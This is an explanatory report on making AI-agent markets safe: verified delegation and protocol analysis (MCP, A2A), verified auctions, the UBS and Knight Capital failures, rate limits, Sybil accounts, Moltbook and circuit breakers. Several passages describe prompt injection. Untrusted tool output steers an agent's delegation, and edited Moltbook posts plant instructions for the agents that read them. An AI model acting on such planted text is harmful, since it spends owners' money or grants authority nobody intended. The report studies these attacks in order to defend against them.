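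The fix is to accept a grant only if the sender holds the permission being granted. The invariant then follows by induction for any number of agents. The check ensures that each new grant satisfies it, and earlier grants still satisfy it because a grant never removes anyone's permissions.

That argument fails if agents can also take permissions back. Suppose A lets B buy, B passes the permission on to C, and A then cancels its grant to B. B no longer holds the permission, but its grant to C is still in force. The platform therefore has to cancel any grant whose giver has lost the permission, and repeat this until none are left.

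### Five agent protocols

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to five published agent protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) lets agents hand tasks to each other. The other three deal with identity across networks (ANP), agents' life cycles (ACP), and coding agents' access to editors and files (ACP-Client). The study extends an earlier version, *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026).

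No formal models of these protocols existed, so the team had to build them from ordinary prose. Their software helps to extract each requirement and stores it with a link to the passage it came from. It rejects any record whose passage does not appear in the document. If a passage has two possible meanings, the model includes both. The software then translates the records into TLA+, a language for describing systems by their starting states, permitted steps and invariants. A model checker called TLC searches for counterexamples. Where possible, the team replays each counterexample on the software libraries that developers use to build agents.

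Applying eleven checks to each of the five protocols gave 55 combinations. Ten did not apply or went unchecked, ten passed, and 35 failed at the specification level. All five protocols failed the checks on credentials, user consent and complete audit records. The team ran 80 tests on real software and counts 12 of the 35 findings as confirmed. Twelve is probably an undercount, because the paper's summary of the tests also lists confirmed failures for ANP and ACP-Client that are missing from the total.

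A failed check doesn't always mean that somebody broke a rule. Zheng and colleagues therefore sort the failures by what the specification requires:

| Wording in the specification | What a failure means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" | Someone broke a requirement | MCP servers must clean the output of tools, but the standard library passes it on unchanged |
| "Should" | Someone ignored a recommendation | MCP recommends limits on how long credentials last, so a credential can outlive its session |
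| Nothing | The requirement is missing | A2A sets no limit on the permissions an agent may pass on |

The distinction determines who has to act. A developer can fix a library that breaks a requirement, but only the people who maintain A2A can add a delegation limit to its specification. The A2A failure is essentially the same as the one in the three-agent example, where an agent passes on more permissions than it received.

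The evidence for the MCP failure is strong, since all the test injections also passed through three official servers unchanged. But it is hard to see how anyone could fully comply with this requirement, because checking the form of a text can't reliably find harmful instructions in it. The tests show that the library does no cleaning, which is a weaker criticism than failing to do something achievable.

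### When two protocols meet

Agents often use several protocols at once. Software that carries information from one protocol to another is called a bridge, and it may be the program that runs the agent. Zheng and colleagues built eight models that each joined two protocols, or two copies of the same one. They checked 43 security properties across the joins and found counterexamples to 30 of them.

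In the model that joins MCP to A2A, text from an untrusted tool reaches the coordinating agent and influences what it delegates. As a result, another agent gets more authority than anyone intended. Neither audit log contains the whole sequence, because the bridge lies outside both protocols.

Zheng and colleagues describe these as failures that emerge only under composition. That is true in that neither model alone contains the full path from a tool's output to excess authority. But each protocol already had a relevant weakness, since MCP let untrusted text through and A2A did not limit delegation, so this is not a case of two sound protocols becoming unsound when joined. The models with ANP come closer to that. ANP verifies identities properly, but a verified agent can still send harmful content or pass on too much authority.

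The 30 out of 43 also doesn't estimate how often real deployments fail. The team chose the properties, and 31 of the 43 are specifically about whether joining the protocols opens a path for an attack. Most of the combinations were only modeled, because there was no production bridge to test. Two of them, a chain of MCP servers and MCP with ACP-Client, have some support from tests on real software.

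Neither protocol's maintainers are responsible for the joint failure, because the rule that would prevent it concerns both protocols. The rule might be that text from a tool must never increase the authority that an agent delegates, but MCP doesn't define delegation and A2A doesn't define tools. The rule belongs in the bridge, which neither specification covers, so a researcher who finds the problem has nobody obvious to report it to. Zheng and colleagues examined who was responsible for each control in four of the protocols. They found only one security control, ANP's identity check, that a specification assigned to someone and the software also enforced. In 18 of the 32 gaps they found, the specification named a responsible party, but the library gave that party no way to enforce the control.

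A platform operator can take on part of this responsibility. In the computing-time market, the platform can apply the repaired delegation rule to every grant. The rule then holds regardless of which protocol carried the instruction or what text persuaded the agent to make the request. An attacker could still misuse permissions the agent legitimately holds. To limit that, the operator can require a written contract for each bridge, as in Zheng and colleagues' models, that lists what the bridge may read, change and do.

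### What went wrong in the UBS dark pool

Financial trading venues have had to publish rules and make their software follow them for much longer than agent platforms have. One well-documented failure involved a dark pool run by the bank UBS. A dark pool is a private venue where buyers and sellers trade shares without displaying their orders publicly. UBS's was the largest in the United States by value of trades in the second quarter of 2014.

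US rules bar such venues from accepting orders priced in fractions of a cent for shares that cost $1 or more. UBS had stated in a regulatory filing that it accepted only whole-cent orders and would screen for others. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2015) found that the venue had accepted hundreds of millions of sub-cent orders between 2008 and 2011.

Many of the sub-cent orders came from an order type that UBS had pitched mainly to high-frequency traders and market makers. If the best bid on the market was $50.00 and the best offer was $50.02, a trader could use it to bid $50.002. The venue ranked orders by price and then by arrival time, so this bid went ahead of every bid at $50.00, at a cost of a fifth of a cent per share. Tens of millions of other sub-cent orders came from technical faults, mainly a coding error in UBS's own order router. The venue should have rejected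 the router's sub-cent orders but didn't.

The venue also had an undisclosed feature that kept some orders from trading with those of high-frequency firms. UBS had told subscribers that priority depended on price and then time, and the SEC found that this feature made the statement false. UBS agreed to pay more than $14.4 million without admitting or denying the findings. The total included a $12 million penalty, the largest against such a venue at the time, according to the SEC's announcement (2015).

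A proof that the venue ranked higher bids first would not have prevented any of this. The sub-cent orders went ahead because the ranking worked but the check on incoming prices failed. The hidden feature was not part of the published rules.

### A ranking that goes in a circle

After the settlement, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, turned the rules in UBS's updated filing of June 2015 into a formal model of about 800 lines. They analysed it with Imandra, their company's verification software, and found a flaw unrelated to the SEC's case.

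The filing distinguished firm orders from conditional indications, which invite a trade without committing to it. As Ignatovich and Passmore read it, the venue ranked firm orders by price and then time, but conditional ones by price, then size, then time. If a firm and a conditional order had the same price and time, the firm one came first. Now take three orders at $10:

| Order | Type | Arrival time | Size |
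|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm | 237 | Any |
| 2 | Conditional | 237 | Larger |
| 3 | Conditional | 236 | Smaller |

Order 1 ranks above order 2 because it is firm and they arrived together. Order 2 ranks above order 3 because it is larger. But order 3 ranks above order 1 because it arrived earlier. No list can satisfy all three comparisons, so a program sorting these orders may put any of them first, depending on which pairs it compares.

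This kind of mistake is easy to miss because each rule sounds reasonable on its own. Imandra reported the problem within two seconds, and it has published a version of the model that anyone can use to rerun the analysis. A designer can rule out such circles by ranking all orders on the same criteria in the same sequence, for example by price, then firm orders before conditional ones, then time.

Ignatovich and Passmore did not consult UBS or see its code, and they acknowledge that the filing was ambiguous, so the real software may have ranked orders sensibly. They also had a commercial interest, since their study was the winning entry in a competition run by UBS. But the circular ranking follows from the rules as they encoded them, and readers can check it by hand.

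The case study also shows how to express the claim that a venue has no hidden restrictions on who trades with whom. If two situations have identical disclosed restrictions, and each has a buyer and a seller with compatible prices, the orders must trade in both situations or in neither. This rule compares two possible executions, so a reference monitor cannot enforce it, but someone with a complete model of the venue can prove that the venue meets it. *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (Passmore and Ignatovich, 2017) later made the general case for applying such methods in finance and set out open problems.

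### Matching orders with a proved program

Other researchers have proved properties of the matching program itself. *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets* (Sarswat and Singh, 2020) covered orders for a single unit, and *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (2021) extended the work to orders of any size. The fullest version is *Double Auctions* by Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024), who wrote about 450 lemmas and theorems in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer.

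They study auctions in which the venue collects orders for a while and then matches them all at once. Each buyer states a quantity and a maximum price, and each seller a quantity and a minimum price. One buy order is more competitive than another if its price is higher, or if the prices are equal and it arrived earlier. For sellers, a lower price is more competitive. A matching is a set of trades that respects everyone's prices and quantities, and it can have these properties:

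- It is *fair* if, whenever an order trades at all, every more competitive order on the same side trades in full.
- It is *uniform* if every trade takes place at the same price.
- It is *maximum* if no other matching trades more units.
- It is *optimal uniform* if it is uniform and no other uniform matching trades more units.

A venue cannot always have all of these. Suppose two buyers offer $10 and $6 for an hour of computing time, and two sellers ask $4 and $8. At any single price, they can trade at most one hour. If prices can differ, they can trade two, because the $10 buyer can trade with the $8 seller and the $6 buyer with the $4 seller.

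Garg and colleagues therefore wrote two programs and proved that one always produces a fair and optimal uniform matching and the other a fair and maximum matching. Both theorems hold for any finite set of orders in which each order has its own identifier and timestamp. Neither depends on why agents placed the orders, so both cover malicious agents as well.

The uniform program sorts the buyers from the highest price down and the sellers from the lowest price up. It matches the buyer and seller at the top of the two lists for as many units as both can trade, removes whatever it has filled, and repeats. It stops when the best remaining buyer offers less than the best remaining seller asks. All matched buyers and sellers then trade at the last matched seller's asking price, which is acceptable to them because every matched buyer offered at least that much and every matched seller asked for no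 more.

Another theorem makes it possible to check an existing exchange without seeing its code. If two fair matchings of the same orders have the same total volume, every order trades the same quantity in both. To see why, suppose buyer *b* gets more in the first matching than in the second. The totals are equal, so another buyer *c* must get more in the second than in the first. If *b* is more competitive than *c*, the second matching is unfair, because *c* trades there while *b* is not completely filled. If *c* is more competitive, the first matching is unfair for the same reason. The argument for sellers is the same.

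An auditor can therefore run the proved program on an exchange's orders and compare the quantities with the exchange's own. If any differ, the exchange's matching was not both fair and optimal uniform, or its records were wrong. If all agree, the matching was fair, and the auditor only needs to check that there was one price.

Garg and colleagues did this for 100 large stocks on one day at a real exchange. The checker reported violations in three. In each, the exchange had not matched a sell order that would accept any price. The raw data also contained an odd update to the order, stamped with exactly the auction's time and price. The team suspects that the exchange's system generated these updates under a rule they didn't know about. So the checker showed that the exchange's behaviour differed from the textbook rules, but not whether the difference was a mistake.

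Many venues match each order as soon as it arrives. In *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022), Garg and Sarswat proved that any two programs for such a venue produce essentially the same trades at every moment if both have three properties: more competitive waiting orders trade first, no two orders that could trade with each other are left waiting, and the system never loses, invents or alters an order. They also proved that a particular program has all three properties, and *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (2024) describes a faster program.

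These results take the timestamps as given. If two agents send identical orders and a slower network connection makes the first one sent arrive second, the program correctly favours the one that arrived first. Fairness in this sense also does not guarantee that agents have any reason to state their true prices, which is a question for mechanism design.

### From the model to the running market

Zheng and colleagues limited each search to 12 operations and small numbers of agents, usually three or four. The 35 failures they found normally apply to larger systems too, because a larger system normally contains the smaller one. The 10 passes are weaker evidence, because they only rule out failures within those limits.

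Such limits are hard to avoid. With three agents and two permissions, there are 12 possible grants, each of which is either in force or not, so the search covers at most 4,096 states. Four agents give almost 17 million states, and five give about a trillion. An inductive proof has no such limit, but it takes more work. It usually makes sense to run a small search first, since it finds many mistakes with little effort, and to attempt a proof only when the search finds nothing.

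Neither method helps if the designer specifies the wrong property. Suppose that, under the repaired delegation rule, A lets B buy, B passes the permission to C, and C passes it back to B. A then cancels its grant. The platform looks for grants whose giver no longer holds the permission and finds none, because B still holds it from C and C still holds it from B. The invariant is true, yet A's cancellation has had no effect. The designer should have required that every permission can be traced back through a chain of grants to an agent that started with it.

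The auction theorems have a similar weakness, because a maximum matching is not always the best one. In the example with two buyers and two sellers, the two trades produce a total gain of $4, measured by the stated prices, because the buyers value the hours at $16 and the sellers at $12. The single trade between the $10 buyer and the $4 seller produces a gain of $6. The program proven to maximize volume therefore leaves the traders worse off overall, and a proof assistant would not detect this because the theorem is true.

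People also disagree about which properties matter. Acharya and Gupta (2026) use four security properties for MCP in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, while Zheng and colleagues use eleven checks. An operator who advertises a "formally verified" platform should therefore publish the exact statements proved, and owners should read them before relying on the label.

The last problem is that the software in use may differ from the model. Sometimes the difference is harmless. One of the failures that Zheng and colleagues found in their model of MCP did not occur in the real software, because the underlying web connection provided the missing protection. In the UBS case, however, the problem was entirely due to such a difference. Passmore (2024) still lists whether a venue's software conforms to its design among the difficult questions for operators.

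One solution is to generate the software from the proof. Coq can turn a proved program into ordinary code, and Garg and colleagues produced their checker this way. This removes one source of error, but other code still has to prepare the input. The three violations they reported disappeared when they removed sell orders without a price limit from the data, so a choice made outside the proof determined the result.

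Another solution is to keep the existing software and compare it with the model every day. In a comment to the SEC about the trading venue IEX, Imandra's developers recommended running the formal design on each day's trading data and reporting any difference to the regulator. The operator of an agent platform could do the same with its log and rerun the model checker whenever the rules change.

This kind of monitoring only finds errors after the trades have happened, and somebody then has to act on them. In March 2010 UBS staff received an automated report that one of the bank's trading systems was sending sub-cent orders to other venues. They decided to wait for a replacement system expected within two months, but the old one was still producing such orders in September.

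## Capping the speed and size of what agents can do

An error or an attack keeps doing damage until somebody notices and stops it. A platform operator can limit the damage in advance by capping how fast each agent may act and how large each action may be. In the computing-time market, the $50 limit already caps the size of an order, but an agent can still place twenty such orders in one second.

### The token bucket

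The usual tool for capping speed is a token bucket, which permits a fixed burst of actions and then a fixed number per second. Many internet providers use one to limit customers' download speeds, according to the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*. For a market, the platform keeps a count of tokens for each account and follows three rules:

1. The account starts with *b* tokens.
2. It gains *r* tokens per second but never holds more than *b*.
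3. The platform accepts an order only if the account has at least one token, and then removes one. Otherwise it refuses the order.

In any period of *t* seconds, the platform accepts at most *b* + *rt* orders from the account. The account has at most *b* tokens when the period begins and gains at most *rt* more before it ends. Each accepted order uses one token, and the count never falls below zero, so the platform cannot accept more orders than there are tokens. This limit holds whatever the agent does, provided that the platform uses its own clock and checks for a token and removes it in one indivisible step.

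Suppose *b* is 5 and *r* is 0.1, so an account gains a token every ten seconds. In one minute, an agent can place at most 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 orders, worth $550, and all 200 agents together can place orders worth at most $110,000. Emptying a $1,000 account takes twenty $50 orders, and 5 + 0.1*t* reaches 20 only when *t* is 150, so an agent needs at least 150 seconds to waste its starting balance.

The textbook lists two alternatives to refusing an excess packet of data: delaying it or marking it as lower priority. In a market, refusing an excess order is probably safer than delaying it, because the agent may no longer want to trade at that price by the time the order goes through.

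A cap on the number of orders penalizes agents that make many small purchases. Routers often charge one token per byte instead of one per packet, and a market could charge one token per dollar. A bucket that holds 250 tokens and gains 5 per second would still allow up to $550 in a minute, but an agent could send 55,000 one-cent orders in that minute and overload the platform. The operator can prevent this by checking every order against two buckets, one that counts orders and one that counts dollars.

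A second bucket can limit orders over a longer period. With only the first bucket, an agent whose owner keeps refilling its account could place 8,645 orders in a day, worth up to $432,250. If each order must also take a token from a second bucket that holds 100 tokens and gains one every ten minutes, the daily maximum falls to 244 orders, worth up to $12,200.

### Losses before somebody steps in

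Let *T* be the number of seconds between the start of a problem and the moment the operator blocks the account, and let *v* be the largest permitted order in dollars. The agent can commit at most *v*(*b* + *rT*) dollars in that time, or the account balance if that is less. With the numbers above, the limit is $400 if the operator takes 30 seconds and $850 if the operator takes two minutes. The actual loss is usually smaller because the computing time is worth something.

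A designer can also use the formula in reverse. Suppose the owners will tolerate a loss of $500 per account and the operator needs five minutes to respond. That allows ten orders, five of them in the initial burst. The other five must be spread over at least five minutes, so the account can gain at most one token a minute.

*T* has to include the time before anybody notices the problem, which may be most of *T*. The account balance is a second limit that does not depend on the operator, but it disappears if the owner sets up automatic refills.

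### Forty accounts, one firm

The limit applies to each account separately, so a firm with 40 accounts can place orders worth $22,000 a minute without breaking any rule.

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, the paper that gave the problem its name, argues that an open network cannot prevent this in practice unless some central authority vouches for identities. Without one, the only direct way for two accounts to prove that they are separate is to do something that a single party could not, such as solve two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proves four results about such tests:

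- The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest member. A party with 40 times that member's resources can therefore pass it 40 times. Computing puzzles would work especially badly in a market whose members sell computing time.
- If the accounts take the test at different times, one party can create as many as it wants by reusing the same resources.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, a party that controls enough accounts can vouch for an unlimited number of others.
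- If members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even a party with minimal resources can get several identities. Suppose there are 200 honest members and a newcomer needs five to vouch for it. The attacker presents one identity to the first five members, another to the next five, and so on, and ends up with 40.

Douceur's assumptions favor the defenders, since every message arrives and honest members follow the protocol perfectly. But the results apply to networks without a central authority, and the computing-time market has an operator who can act as one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. The authority has to make sure that each party gets exactly one identity, though, and Douceur does not explain how.

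An operator has three main remedies, each of which adds an assumption to the guarantee:

| Remedy | What the operator does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Verified owners | Checks each owner's legal identity before opening an account | Documents are hard to fake, and one party can't cheaply set up many companies |
| Limits per owner | Makes all of an owner's accounts share one bucket | The operator knows which accounts belong together |
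| Deposits | Requires money for each account | The attacker has limited money and stands to lose it |

The last assumption matters because a refundable deposit costs very little. Forty accounts tie up $40,000 in the computing-time market, but borrowing that much for a day at 5% annual interest costs about $5.50. The deposit is a real deterrent only if the operator can keep it when the owner breaks the rules.

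Deposits can also make it pointless to split accounts. Suppose the bucket counts dollars, and each deposited dollar adds 25 cents to its size and half a cent per second to its refill rate. An account with $1,000 gets the same $550 a minute as before. A firm that divides the $1,000 equally among 40 accounts gets one-fortieth as much for each, so its total stays the same. This works even if nobody knows who owns which account, but it lets a rich firm act much faster than a poor one.

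### Mass registration on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, had no rate limit on registration, so anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop. The security firm Wiz gained access to the site's database within days of its opening. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

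According to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. If the total of 1.5 million included them, one person created a third of the accounts and everybody else averaged about 59 each. Nagli also told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one.

A limit per owner would have helped only partly, because Moltbook identified owners by their accounts on the social network X, and one person can have several. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined 18,651 of these accounts. About 31% had no followers, and another 7% had names in a pattern typical of automated sign-ups. Some of these accounts probably belonged to real people who had joined X just to use Moltbook, but an operator could not safely assume that each account belonged to a different person.

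It is harder to tell how many of the agents that posted shared a controller. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 31% of 22,020 agents shared a base name with at least two others, as in "MoltBot_1" and "MoltBot_2". *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for identical posts, matching activity times, numbered names and agents that replied to themselves, and found at least one of these signs in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. One post appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. These signs don't prove common control. Unrelated owners could easily have chosen "Gpt", the base name of one of the largest groups, and many people could have copied the repeated post, which was a command to create a digital token.

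Wiz also found that anyone could take over any account with a single request, because the database exposed every agent's secret key. Moltbook fixed this within hours of Wiz's report. Before then, an attacker could have spread actions over thousands of accounts with real, separate owners. Verifying owners does not prevent this, so limits per owner also depend on stopping attackers from stealing keys in bulk.

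*When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that agents must solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle normally meant to keep software out, before they can post. This may slow a mass operation down, but by Douceur's argument it cannot show that two accounts have different owners. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and a Meta executive described the site as a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners", according to The Decoder. Wiz's findings suggest that the link between agents and owners was weak, at least at launch.

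### How platforms identify agents now

As of late 2026, websites can often tell which service sent an agent but not which person it works for, and one service may send agents for millions of people. One way to identify the service is Web Bot Auth, a protocol in which the service signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own web domain. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a website can then use the public key to verify the sender's identity.

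Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and carries much of their traffic, argued in November 2026 that websites bear the cost of disputed purchases and stolen passwords involving AI agents. It now offers them a "Hashed User ID", which lets them block one abusive user without blocking everyone on the same service, according to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. A website could use such an identifier to set a limit per user, but a person with accounts at three agent services would presumably still look like three users.

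The standards for identifying agents are unfinished. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan also asks how identification would affect the privacy of the people behind the agents.

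Anonymous credentials might reduce the conflict between privacy and rate limits. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a website limit how often agents visit without linking a request to a particular sender. Cloudflare is contributing to related work, which it describes as at an early stage. Somebody still has to decide who gets a credential, and one person who obtains 40 could exceed the intended limit.

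Some agents carry no identification. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that an agent working through its owner's browser may be impossible to distinguish from the owner. A website open to the public has to deal with such visitors, but the computing-time market can avoid most of the problem by opening accounts only for verified firms and requiring a signature on every order.

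### Sharing capacity among greedy senders

Per-account limits do not ensure that the platform can handle all the accounts at once. If each agent can send a burst of five orders, 200 agents can send 1,000 orders in the same instant. According to the textbook, the combined burst gets this large only when every sender bursts at the same moment. That may be rare for unrelated internet traffic, but agents running on the same model may well react to the same news at the same time.

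If the platform can handle 100 orders per second, it needs a rule for whose orders go first. Under first come, first served, an agent that floods the platform makes everyone else wait. Fair queueing avoids this by keeping a separate queue for each agent and taking from each in turn. When an agent has nothing waiting, the others use its turn. A token bucket would leave that agent's allowance unused, but it limits each agent even when the platform is quiet, so an operator may want both.

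Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* (1995) uses game theory to analyse this kind of rule. In its model, senders choose how fast to send orders to a shared server, and each wants high volume but short queues. Orders arrive at random times and take a random time to process. The paper compares first come, first served with a rule called Fair Share.

Suppose agent A sends 10 orders per second on average and agent B sends 80. Fair Share gives top priority to all of A's orders and to an equal 10 per second of B's. B's other 70 wait until no top-priority orders are left. A's delay therefore depends only on the 20 top-priority orders per second. These are A's average delays, including processing time:

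| B's orders per second | First come, first served | Fair Share |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.1 seconds | 0.0125 seconds |
| 89 | 1 second | 0.0125 seconds |

If B sends nine more orders per second, A waits ten times as long under first come, first served, but A's wait doesn't change under Fair Share. In general, let *N* be the number of senders and *x* one sender's rate as a fraction of the server's capacity. If *Nx* is below 1, Fair Share keeps the average number of that sender's orders in the queue to at most *x*/(1 − *Nx*), the average if every sender sent at that rate, even if the other senders are malicious.

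Shenker also proves that if senders pursue their own interests, Fair Share has exactly one equilibrium, a set of rates at which no sender can gain by changing only its own. Any reasonable method of trial and error leads to this equilibrium, where no sender would prefer another's combination of volume and delay. First come, first served guarantees none of this. Shenker also shows that no rule in a broad class, including these two, always leads to an efficient outcome, so another allocation may be better for some senders and worse for none.

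Fair Share differs from fair queueing. Shenker says the two come from the same intuition but does not claim that they are mathematically related, so the theorems do not directly cover a platform that uses fair queueing. Simulations of fair queueing have shown similar benefits, including protection from badly behaved senders.

Both rules also depend on identifying senders correctly. If one firm holds 40 of the 200 accounts and keeps them all busy, fair queueing can give it a fifth of the capacity. Shenker mentions that programs on the internet use a similar trick, opening several connections at once to get more than their share.

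### Limits at the entry to a market

In August 2012 faulty software cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. A technician updated seven of the program's eight servers but missed the last. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, so some orders reactivated it on the eighth server. The function was supposed to check when a customer's order had been filled and stop sending, but Knight had broken that check in 2005 and never retested it.

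The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, averaging about 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. Staff could see them growing on a screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated the old function there too.

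The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010 to prevent this sort of accident. The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates (SEC, 2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

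Knight had several checks on orders before they reached the faulty program, but too few on the orders it sent out. A cap works best at the last point before the market, because any software after the cap can multiply the orders. In the computing-time market, the platform's monitor is at that point, so its limits still hold if an owner's software multiplies orders. Even if the owner refilled the account automatically and nobody intervened for 45 minutes, one account could place at most 275 orders, worth $13,750.

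The market access rule also requires brokers to apply the financial limits to all of a customer's orders together, so each owner has a single limit, enforced by a firm that deals directly with them. An operator of an agent market could similarly make each agent service responsible for a combined limit on the agents it brings in.

Limits on individual firms do not stop many firms from moving prices together, which is why stock markets also use market-wide pauses.

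### When one action is enough

A cap on the number of actions limits harm only if the harm from each action is also capped. If no single action can cause more than *D* dollars of damage, an account can cause at most *D*(*b* + *rt*) in *t* seconds. In the computing-time market, a buyer can lose at most $50 on an order. But if an agent gives another agent permission to withdraw its owner's money, the owner can lose the whole balance from that one action. An agent can also reveal its owner's password in a single message.

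One action can also set off many others. Before Moltbook fixed its database, anyone could edit an existing post to insert instructions for the agents that read it. In the computing-time market, a message that persuaded the other 199 agents to buy could lead them to spend $109,450 within a minute, even though each stayed within its own limit.

An operator can require more tokens for actions that could do more damage, but this requires a good estimate of the damage. It also doesn't help with an action that is unacceptable even once. For example, a limit of one database deletion a day still lets an agent delete the first database.

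For such actions, Loosemore recommends asking the owner for fresh confirmation, giving a receipt, and providing a way to undo the result. The platform could also hold every large withdrawal for a day so the owner has time to cancel it. Both measures depend on people reading what the platform sends them. Before the market opened on the morning of Knight's accident, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them.

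## Slowing and pausing a market

If all 200 agents in the computing-time market sell at once, the price can collapse even though each stays within its own rate limit. Stock exchanges have the same problem with people and trading programs. Their usual remedy is a circuit breaker, which pauses or restricts trading.

### The choices in a circuit breaker

The designer of a circuit breaker has to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, which trading to stop, how long to stop it for, and how to start again. US stock markets now use three sets of answers:

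| Choice | Whole market | One share, regular hours | One share, overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The S&P 500 index against the previous day's close | Prices against the average trade of the last five minutes | Prices against the day's close and the last sale by 7:45 p.m. |
| Threshold | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | Usually 5% either way for large companies, 10% for others | Usually 20% either way |
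| Scope | All shares | That share, on every venue | That share, on every venue |
| Pause | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day | Five minutes, if the price is stuck at the limit for 15 seconds | None automatically, but the share's main exchange may halt it |
| Restart | Auction | Auction | After the overnight session |

The market-wide halts go back to 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 20% in one day. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, regulators wanted to let investors stop and gather information instead of trading in a panic. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey that the designs rested "largely on intuition and trial and error". Each of the first two levels can stop trading only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m.

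The limits for single shares, called price bands, came after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Some shares in large companies briefly traded for a cent. Under the current rules, if a large company's shares have a recent average price of $25, they can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest selling offer falls to $23.75 and nobody takes or cancels it within 15 seconds, trading in those shares stops for five minutes.

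Prices that get stuck at the edge of a band usually move off it within those 15 seconds. This happened 97,195 times in 2025, but only 10,763 pauses followed, according to the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The pauses averaged about 43 a day, mostly in the shares of smaller companies. A platform for agents could copy this two-stage design, which interrupts trading only if a short wait doesn't clear the problem.

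Major US exchanges scheduled their first overnight session for 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trading through brokers and private venues made up only 0.8% of volume in the second quarter of 2026, so a single large order can move prices a long way. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets the lower overnight price limit 20% below the lower of two reference prices and the upper limit 20% above the higher one. A share that closes at $100 and falls to $90 after bad news in the evening can therefore trade between $72 and $120. Low-priced shares have a proportionally wider band, because each limit must be at least $3 from its reference price if the share closed at $1 or more. A $5 share can trade between $2 and $8.

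The overnight bands end at 4 a.m. and the regular ones start at 9:30 a.m. The exchanges left this gap on purpose because they wanted prices to be free to respond to company results, which often come out in those hours. They call the overnight rules a first phase and plan to revise them once they have data.

### What the rule guarantees

A circuit breaker can guarantee that no trade takes place outside the price band or during a halt. Nobody can prove from the rule alone that it will stop a crash, because that depends on how the participants react.

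The guarantee is easy to prove for the computing-time market. The platform records whether the market is paused, and the monitor accepts a trade only if the market is not paused. As with balances, the check and the trade must form one indivisible step. The earlier results about balances still hold because a pause only removes possible steps.

A pause can break a liveness property, though. If it also stops refunds, buyers can't get their money back when their orders expire, so the platform should pause trades but keep processing refunds and cancellations. A timer should end the pause, because if somebody has to approve the restart, the market stays closed while that person is away. Long pauses also do more harm here than in a stock market. A share can still be sold after a 15-minute pause, but an hour of computing time that starts at noon is partly wasted if nobody can buy it until 12:15.

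A price band guarantees less than it may seem to, because it moves with the price. Take a share with a reference price of $100 and a 5% band. Nobody can sell it below $95. But once trades happen at $95, the average of recent trades falls, and the reference price falls with it. Each reference price stays in force for at least 30 seconds, and the next one can't be more than 5% lower, since no trade in the average was lower than that. After *k* updates, the lowest permitted price is therefore at least

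100 × 0.95^(*k*+1) dollars.

Two updates, which take at least a minute, give $85.74. Ten updates take at least five minutes and give about $57. A real fall would normally be slower, because older trades at higher prices stay in the average for five minutes. Still, the band only limits how fast the price can fall, not how far. The market-wide thresholds instead compare the index with a fixed number, the previous day's close.

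### The record in real crises

Some of the best evidence that a pause can help comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:45 p.m., an automatic rule stopped trading in a heavily traded S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and began to recover soon afterwards, according to the joint investigation by the SEC and the US futures regulator. Five seconds was long enough for some buyers, at least computerised ones, to return. But this is only one case, and the price might have turned at that moment anyway.

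Price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015. Share prices fell sharply at the opening, and SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities that day, mostly exchange-traded funds. These funds hold a basket of shares, and traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the basket. Many of the shares were paused or had not yet opened, so traders couldn't tell what the baskets were worth and stayed away. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 26% below its previous close while the index was down about 5%. The bands didn't prevent this because they followed the fund's own price down.

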